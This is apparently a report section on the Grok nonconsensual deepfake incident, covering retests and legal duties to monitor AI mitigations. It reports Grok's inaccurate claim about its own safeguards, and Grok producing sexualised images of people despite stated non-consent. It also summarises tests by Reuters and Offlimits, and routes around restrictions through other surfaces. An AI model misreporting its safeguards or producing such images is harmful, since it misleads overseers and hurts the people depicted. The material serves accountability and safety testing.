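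The 14 January block reduced the number of sexualised pictures that Grok's account posted publicly on X. This matters to victims because publication multiplies the harm. But *The Guardian* reported two days later that Grok could still turn public photographs of real women into short videos that stripped them to bikinis, and post these on X without any apparent moderation. A tester who tried only still pictures would have missed this.

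On 19 January, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, adds that users could get around the restrictions through Grok's website or Grok Imagine, its tool for pictures and videos. The finding shows that sexual images were still common in the sample, but it does not give a failure rate, because some of the images may have shown invented or consenting adults and the sample did not count requests that Grok refused. AI Forensics had earlier found people in minimal clothing in over half of more than 20,000 images, but the two results are not comparable because the earlier sample counted images rather than conversations.

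Desmarais' newsroom also asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January. Grok refused, and its response stated that users could not "reliably generate naked or half-naked images". A model's description of its own safeguards is not evidence that they work, and this one contradicted what AI Forensics had found a day earlier.

#### Two rounds by Reuters

The news agency Reuters ran the most informative test. Nine reporters in the US and the UK uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, then asked Grok to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. The reporters used colleagues as subjects to avoid harming strangers, and they did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

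The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts.

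The success rate therefore fell from 81.8 to 67.4 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference is:

> 14.4 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.818 × 0.182 ÷ 55 + 0.674 × 0.326 ÷ 43) = 14.4 ± 17.3 percentage points

The true change could be anything from a fall of about 32 points to a rise of about 3, so the two rounds do not show that Grok improved, but they do not rule out a large improvement either. Reuters would have needed about 140 attempts in each round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the one it observed.

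The rounds are only roughly comparable. The second used 43 new prompts rather than exactly repeating the first 55, so its requests may have been harder or easier. Reuters had also asked xAI for comment five days before the second round, which gave the company warning. Some attempts were follow-ups in the same conversation and therefore not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives. The safeguards changed too. The first round began on the day of X's announcement, and the repair of 20 January fell between the rounds. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. xAI repeatedly sent the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies" and did not answer questions about this.

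Even the failed attempts are hard to interpret. Across both rounds, 24 attempts did not produce the requested picture, but Grok's reply described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In others, Grok gave no reply, returned a general error message or showed a different, apparently artificial person. An overloaded server could have caused some of these results, and a working safeguard could have caused others. xAI could use its own records to tell which was which.

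The second round is still strong evidence that the repairs had not solved the problem. Two thirds of the attempts succeeded, with an interval from about 53 to 80 percent. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every identical or near-identical request, so a much lower rate was achievable at the time. Officials in Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks on Grok after X announced its restrictions, but they would have done better to wait for a retest.

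### The Dutch ruling

The dispute over whether the repairs worked reached court in February, when Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies. In a letter of 6 March, the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok could still generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. On 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to make a video of a real person stripping, from a photograph of him and a request in Dutch. Grok did not check whether he had agreed.

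xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not pay for what malicious users do, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The first half of this argument is true of every safeguard. But Offlimits needed no elaborate trick, and a service that does not check consent at all cannot attribute every failure to unusually determined users.

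The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Offlimits on 26 March. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that the companies had not shown that their measures worked. They had shown that they installed filters, but Offlimits had screenshots of content that still got past them.

The companies also admitted they had never tested prompts that specified an age under 18, because such a test would be illegal. The court found this inconsistent with their claim that Grok could not produce child abuse material. A developer that cannot lawfully run a test should report that part of its safeguards as untested and describe any substitute it used.

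The ruling bars xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaks that rule, and the companies must tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied. Each company faces a fine of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, a cap reached after 100 days. Offlimits (2026) reads the ban as worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live. The judge issued the order in summary proceedings, so it does not finally settle liability.

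### Where the case stands

*Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images* (Mullick, 2026) reported in June that Canada's privacy watchdog had found a violation of privacy law. The same week, the magazine *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American official on Grok's website. *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026) adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. Because pictures that are still online may date from before a repair, they prove only that the company had not finished removing the results of earlier failures, not that the current filter fails.

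In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Such a suit may deter others, but it does not change the product. Later that month, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). She is seeking a guarantee that the harm will not recur, which is one of the remedies in the UN Guiding Principles.

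British regulation had much the same gap as the January repairs. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could investigate the sharing of illegal images on X but not their creation by the standalone Grok service, because the law does not generally cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one user. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a separate investigation of X and xAI that covers Grok's safeguards. Ofcom also planned to audit X and Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

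Ofcom's case was still open at its latest update, on 14 October, with no provisional decision against X. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and promised further news before the end of the year. The European Commission's investigation, which began on 26 January, was also still open in early December, when Vergnolle urged the Commission to make clear that platforms must include built-in services in their risk assessments.

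### A procedure for retesting

Each January repair addressed the most recent criticism, and outsiders then found the harm in another format or another part of the service. A developer can look for these gaps itself before it announces a repair. People who did not build the repair should run the retest, and the product team should not see the new requests in advance.

1. Repeat the original failures. Testers send the exact requests that failed, with the same pictures and settings, several times each. They should also run them on the old version, if it still exists. If a request no longer fails there either, its success on the new version proves nothing about the repair.
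2. Write fresh variants. For an image tool, these should include leotards as well as bikinis, videos as well as stills, several languages, and requests that approach the goal in small steps. Some testers should search public forums for current tricks, as real abusers do.
3. Test every place that offers the feature. For Grok, this means the account on X, the chatbot inside X, the editing option on pictures, the app on both kinds of phone, the website and Grok Imagine. Testers need free and paid accounts, and connections from several countries.
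4. Send harmless requests, such as changing the colour of a coat or restoring a wedding photograph, to check that the repair has not raised the number of false positives.
5. Repeat the whole test some weeks later with some new variants, and again after any update. By then, users will have had time to find ways around the repair.

The third step requires separate results for each place. Suppose testers send 300 requests for abusive pictures, only 20 of them through the website, where nobody has installed the new filter. If 12 of those 20 succeed and all the others are blocked, the overall success rate is 4 percent, but the rate on the website is 60 percent. People who want abusive pictures will soon move to the website, so the overall rate will rise even if the software stays the same.

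When repeating the test in the fifth step, the developer should compare results for the original requests case by case, as the hospital did with its message assistant. This would have avoided the main weakness of the two Reuters rounds. Even if the retest finds no failures, an image tool that handles millions of requests could still harm many people, so the developer also needs to check samples from live use.

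### Evidence for closing an incident

A company should not close an incident because it has announced a repair, because complaints have stopped or because its lawyers are confident. In the Grok case, the announcement came on 14 January and the lawyers' denial on 6 March, and testers contradicted both within days. The person who closes the incident should work outside the product team and have the following on file:

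- a cause that explains the original failures, confirmed by requests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one
- results for each place, language and kind of request, with upper limits below the promised failure rate
- a rate of wrongful refusals that is still within its own limit
- a second retest some weeks later and a sample of live use, both consistent with the first result
- a record of what the company has done for each known victim, and of any harmful material it has not yet removed
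- a list of what nobody could test, with the reason

If the results don't meet the limit, the feature should stay off or restricted, however long the company has worked on the repair. If the feature passes but some victims are still waiting for a remedy, the company can restart it and keep the incident open for them.

The closing note should also name the events that would reopen the incident, such as one new confirmed picture made by the same route. When X repaired its age gates, Ofcom stopped assessing whether X had complied with its duties to protect children and made no finding, but said it might return to the matter if new information emerged.

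## Legal duties to monitor and update

Several laws require developers or deployers to check their mitigations again, but each law covers only certain companies and certain harms.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What they must check again | What forces an update | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and performance in use | Regular review, new monitoring data or a substantial change | Authorities |
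| EU AI Act, fundamental rights assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some banks and insurers | Who might suffer harm, human oversight and complaint channels | First use, then any change that makes the assessment out of date | The national authority, and the public in summary if the deployer is a public body |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, if they sign | Large-scale risks and the safeguards against them | A material change, a serious incident or, for top models, six months | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
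| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Risks to society and to rights, and the measures against them | One year, or a critical new feature | The European Commission and auditors, later the public |
| UK Online Safety Act | Search services and services where users share content | Risks of illegal content and of harm to children | A planned significant change, or new risk information from Ofcom | Ofcom, and the public in summary for the largest services |
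| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis protocols and referrals | A yearly report from July 2027 | A state office, which publishes the data |
| California SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | The framework for catastrophic risks | One year, or a new or substantially changed model | The public, with redactions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Safety practices, through an independent audit | One year, from 2028 | The auditor |

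### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under Article 9, developers must manage risks throughout each system's life and test the system against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. A threshold could be a limit such as "at most 1 in 100".

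Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers to collect data on how the system performs after sale. Under Article 73, they must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a developer may have to report a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects women, even if it injures nobody. Deployers must also monitor the system, tell the developer about risks they find, and suspend its use if it may be dangerous.

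Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. A council that wants to use AI to help decide who receives benefits must describe, before first use, which groups the system may harm, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. It must update the assessment when any of this changes. A private company that uses AI to sort job applicants does not have to carry out this assessment, although its applicants could be harmed as seriously. Article 27 also does not require the council to consult benefit claimants.

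Most general-purpose chatbots are not high-risk systems, so these duties do not cover the chatbot that leaks home addresses. Data protection law may still apply to it.

#### The postponement

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The reason given in the regulation is that standards, guidance and national authorities were late. The regulation did not change the date for Article 72, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems also start on the later dates.

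The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. Developers of hiring tools who wait for it will have three months to set up their monitoring.

The rules for older systems could discourage repairs. If a developer lawfully sells one unit of a hiring tool before the new start date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change triggers all the duties, including a formal compliance assessment. If the tool ranked older applicants too low and only a redesign would fix this, the developer would face less legal work by leaving the fault alone. Equality law may still force it to act, but an applicant would first have to discover the problem.

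The amendment also affects tests for discrimination, which often need sensitive data such as people's ethnicity. Developers and deployers may now use such data to find and correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk, if no other data would do. They must not share the data with other parties, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. These conditions make it difficult for an outsider to repeat the test, or for the company to run it on the same people after the next update. The company should therefore keep the totals for each group, which it can do without keeping anyone's personal data.

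### The EU ban on "nudification"

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

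The ban covers apps built for this purpose, and also general image tools that meet two conditions. First, people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with the tool, without significant technical changes. Second, the tool lacks reasonable safeguards to "reliably prevent" this and to "correct observed or reported misuse".

The duty to correct misuse requires developers to revise their safeguards when they learn of new misuse. A developer that learns from a victim or a journalist of a new way around its safeguards, and does not block it, can no longer use the original safeguards as a defence. However, the text sets no deadline for correction and does not define "reliably". Few people would call Grok's safeguards reliable after Reuters' second round of tests, but a regulator would have a harder decision if only 2 percent of attempts succeeded. The ban also does not require developers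 to publish their test results.

The ban covers realistic images of "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities". Many of the pictures Grok made in January showed women in bikinis, which the ban may not cover. It also leaves out humiliating fakes that are not sexual, such as a picture of a Muslim woman without her headscarf.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large enough to affect society as a whole. A code of practice from July 2025 describes how they can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign. When the code opened for signature, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta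 refused.

A signatory gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It has to update the report when it has reason to believe that the explanation no longer holds. The code gives four examples:

- the model's abilities change materially, for instance through further training or new tools
- people start to use it differently, or companies build it into other systems
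- a serious incident or a near miss occurs with this model or a similar one
- new findings show that the earlier tests were weaker than the developer thought

If the developer itself plans the change, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model reaches the market. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and review their overall safety framework every year.

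These triggers are more precise than most of the promises Stelling and colleagues found in developers' own frameworks. But the code names only four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they judge for themselves whether these are systemic. A signatory might therefore never report that its model refuses harmless requests in one dialect.

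The public sees a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The European Union notes in its amendment that complying with the code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since then, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are AI.

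### Online platforms and search

The EU's Digital Services Act covers a wider range of rights than the code. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover illegal content, all fundamental rights, elections, gender-based violence, children, and physical and mental health. An independent auditor checks the company's compliance once a year.

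A company must publish its risk assessment and audit within three months of receiving the audit report, and may remove confidential information. The first platforms assessed their risks in the summer of 2023, but their reports did not appear until November 2024. A researcher who wants to know how a company assessed a new image tool could also wait more than a year, and the tool may have changed completely by then.

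How the law applies to a chatbot depends on where people use it. X is a designated platform, so it has to assess any chatbot it builds into its service, such as Grok. A separate chatbot app has the yearly duties only if it counts as a platform or search engine and the Commission has designated it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But the duties do not begin until four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation. The Commission keeps a public list of designated services. A small company does not have to make these assessments, even if its chatbot gives dangerous advice to 50,000 people.

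The UK's Online Safety Act requires a service to assess any significant change to its design or operation before making it. The assessment must cover how the change would affect the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, the risk to them. The service must also keep its existing assessments up to date, and Ofcom's guidance recommends reviewing them at least once a year. Adding a button that lets anyone edit any picture on a social network would clearly be a significant change, so the company would have to assess it before launch, when it can still change the design easily.

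The Act was written for content that users share or search for, so it left a gap for the standalone Grok service. In February 2026, the government promised to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, so a company should check the current text. These duties also leave out many harms that involve no illegal content, such as a chatbot wrongly telling someone that they cannot claim a benefit or refusing harmless questions about Islam.

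### US state laws

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and exempts those that only provide customer service. Operators must adopt and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

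From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. This count can rise for more than one reason, and it does not show whether anyone reached a helpline. Operators could also report the share of crisis conversations that received a complete reply, but the law does not require this. People harmed by a violation can sue, which is a more direct remedy than most of the other laws here provide. The law does not cover discrimination or leaks of personal data.

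Other state laws concern the largest developers and catastrophic risks. Under California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, these companies must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The justification requirement addresses Stelling and colleagues' complaint about unexplained changes. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

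Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028 and could catch a developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework. But California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Fabricated nudes and discriminatory refusals fall far below that, so an audit built around catastrophic risks would not cover them.

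### The OECD's voluntary guidance

The OECD's February guidance (OECD, 2026) covers the whole range of companies involved in AI, from data suppliers and investors to hospitals that use a finished product. Its six steps follow the same logic as the UN Guiding Principles. In step 4, the company tracks whether it has carried out its measures and whether they work.

To apply Step 4, the hospital with the message assistant could look for harms that its earlier assessments overlooked and ask whether risks it once accepted are still acceptable. It could test the assistant in conditions similar to real use, and document the test cases, metrics and tools. It could also ask patients whether the service has got better or worse, and share information about incidents with them. Finally, it could check whether this consultation was timely, accessible and safe, and whether the supplier has prevented the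 harms it promised to prevent.

Nobody can fine the hospital for ignoring this guidance, which calls for "periodic" reviews but sets no fixed dates. Under Step 5, the company should publish how it tracks results and what its measures achieved, with due regard for commercial confidentiality. People can also use the guidance in complaints to National Contact Points, which are offices run by governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. These offices hear complaints about companies but cannot order them to pay.

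OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, called the guidance useful but disappointing. It said the guidance does not list the many harms of AI with detailed examples, does not address governments that use AI for repression, and only implies that other laws and standards are weak on consultation and remedy. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that trade unions made a similar complaint about the missing harms. They called the approach "risk-agnostic" and wanted workers to help monitor risks and decide on mitigations.

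The missing list matters for Step 4 because a company tends to track only the harms it has named. A fixed list would become outdated, but the OECD could have avoided this by presenting it as a minimum. The criticism about other laws is only partly fair. The OECD says that existing frameworks deal less fully with consultation and remedy, but it doesn't specify the gaps in each law. Readers can infer some of them from the guidance's tables of related provisions. For example, the EU AI Act appears in the table for tracking but not in the one for remedy.

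### Oversight after deployment in the UK

In September 2026, a committee of MPs and peers concluded that British law does not protect people adequately from the harms of AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) identifies three problems with oversight after deployment: legal liability is uncertain, risks multiply rapidly, and regulators are limited in what they can do. People often do not know that AI affected a decision about them, so they see no reason to complain. A faulty system can harm very many people before anyone notices.

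The committee also found that the law puts responsibility on the wrong companies. Existing rules apply mainly when somebody uses a system, and developers can too easily pass liability to deployers, who often have less power and are less able to identify the risk. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) adds that regulators cannot test a system before release or block it. The AI Security Institute has no statutory power, so developers work with it voluntarily. The committee does not consider a person's mere presence in the process to be meaningful human involvement, which is consistent with the Joint Research Centre's experiment on recruiters and bankers.

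At least 13 British regulators share responsibility for AI, but none works on AI alone, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A woman who suspects that AI rejected her for a job may not know which one to contact. The committee therefore wants one independent body to receive concerns, monitor harms and punish violations. It also wants due diligence duties for every company in the supply chain, and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

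Ministers do not have to accept these proposals. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations and points out that the government had already promised AI legislation in July 2024. In November, a second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed some of the same gaps in *Guardrails for growth* (2026): no mandatory incident reports, no independent checks on safety claims, and no power to stop dangerous systems.

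### A record that an outsider can check

Whatever the law requires, a company should record every decision about a mitigation, including decisions to change nothing. Each record needs the claim, the test, the result, the decision, the reason and the date of the next review. This example is for the fictional address chatbot.

| Part | Entry | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Set on 4 January: in each app, at most 1 in 100 Spanish requests for a private person's address will succeed, and the chatbot will refuse at most 3 in 100 harmless requests | Whether the company set the limits before the test |
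| Test | 11 to 15 January, version 5.2, all filters on: 2,700 address requests in the text app, 300 in the voice app and 1,000 harmless requests | Whether the requests resemble real ones, and whether a second run gives similar results |
| Result | Text app: 8 leaks (0.3 percent, upper limit 0.5). Voice app: 11 leaks (3.7 percent, upper limit 6). Harmless requests refused: 14 (1.4 percent, upper limit 2.2) | Whether the saved answers support these figures |
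| Decision | The head of safety releases the text app and keeps the voice app switched off | Whether the voice app is really off |
| Reason | The voice app is over the limit. The product team proposed to launch it with a warning to users, but a warning does not protect the people whose addresses leak | Whether the reason fits the result and answers the main objection |
| Next review | 18 July, or earlier after a new model version or one verified leak that puts someone in danger | Whether the review took place |

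The record lists each app's result separately because the combined figure, 19 leaks in 3,000 requests with an upper limit of 0.9 percent, would have hidden the voice app's failure.

An outsider also needs proof that nobody rewrote the claim after seeing the result. The company can send the claim to its auditor before the test starts. If it wants to keep the claim secret for now, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the text, which would no longer match the text if anyone changed a word. The company should record corrections in new, dated entries and leave the old ones in place.

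Different readers need different versions. The public version can contain all six parts but leave out tricks that work and the names of people in the test set. A regulator, an auditor or an embedded assessor should also get the saved answers and the grading rules. A deployer should get the result for the version it uses, so it can compare that with its own tests. The company should tell people who complained about a leak, in language they can understand, what it decided, why, and how to challenge the decision before the next review.
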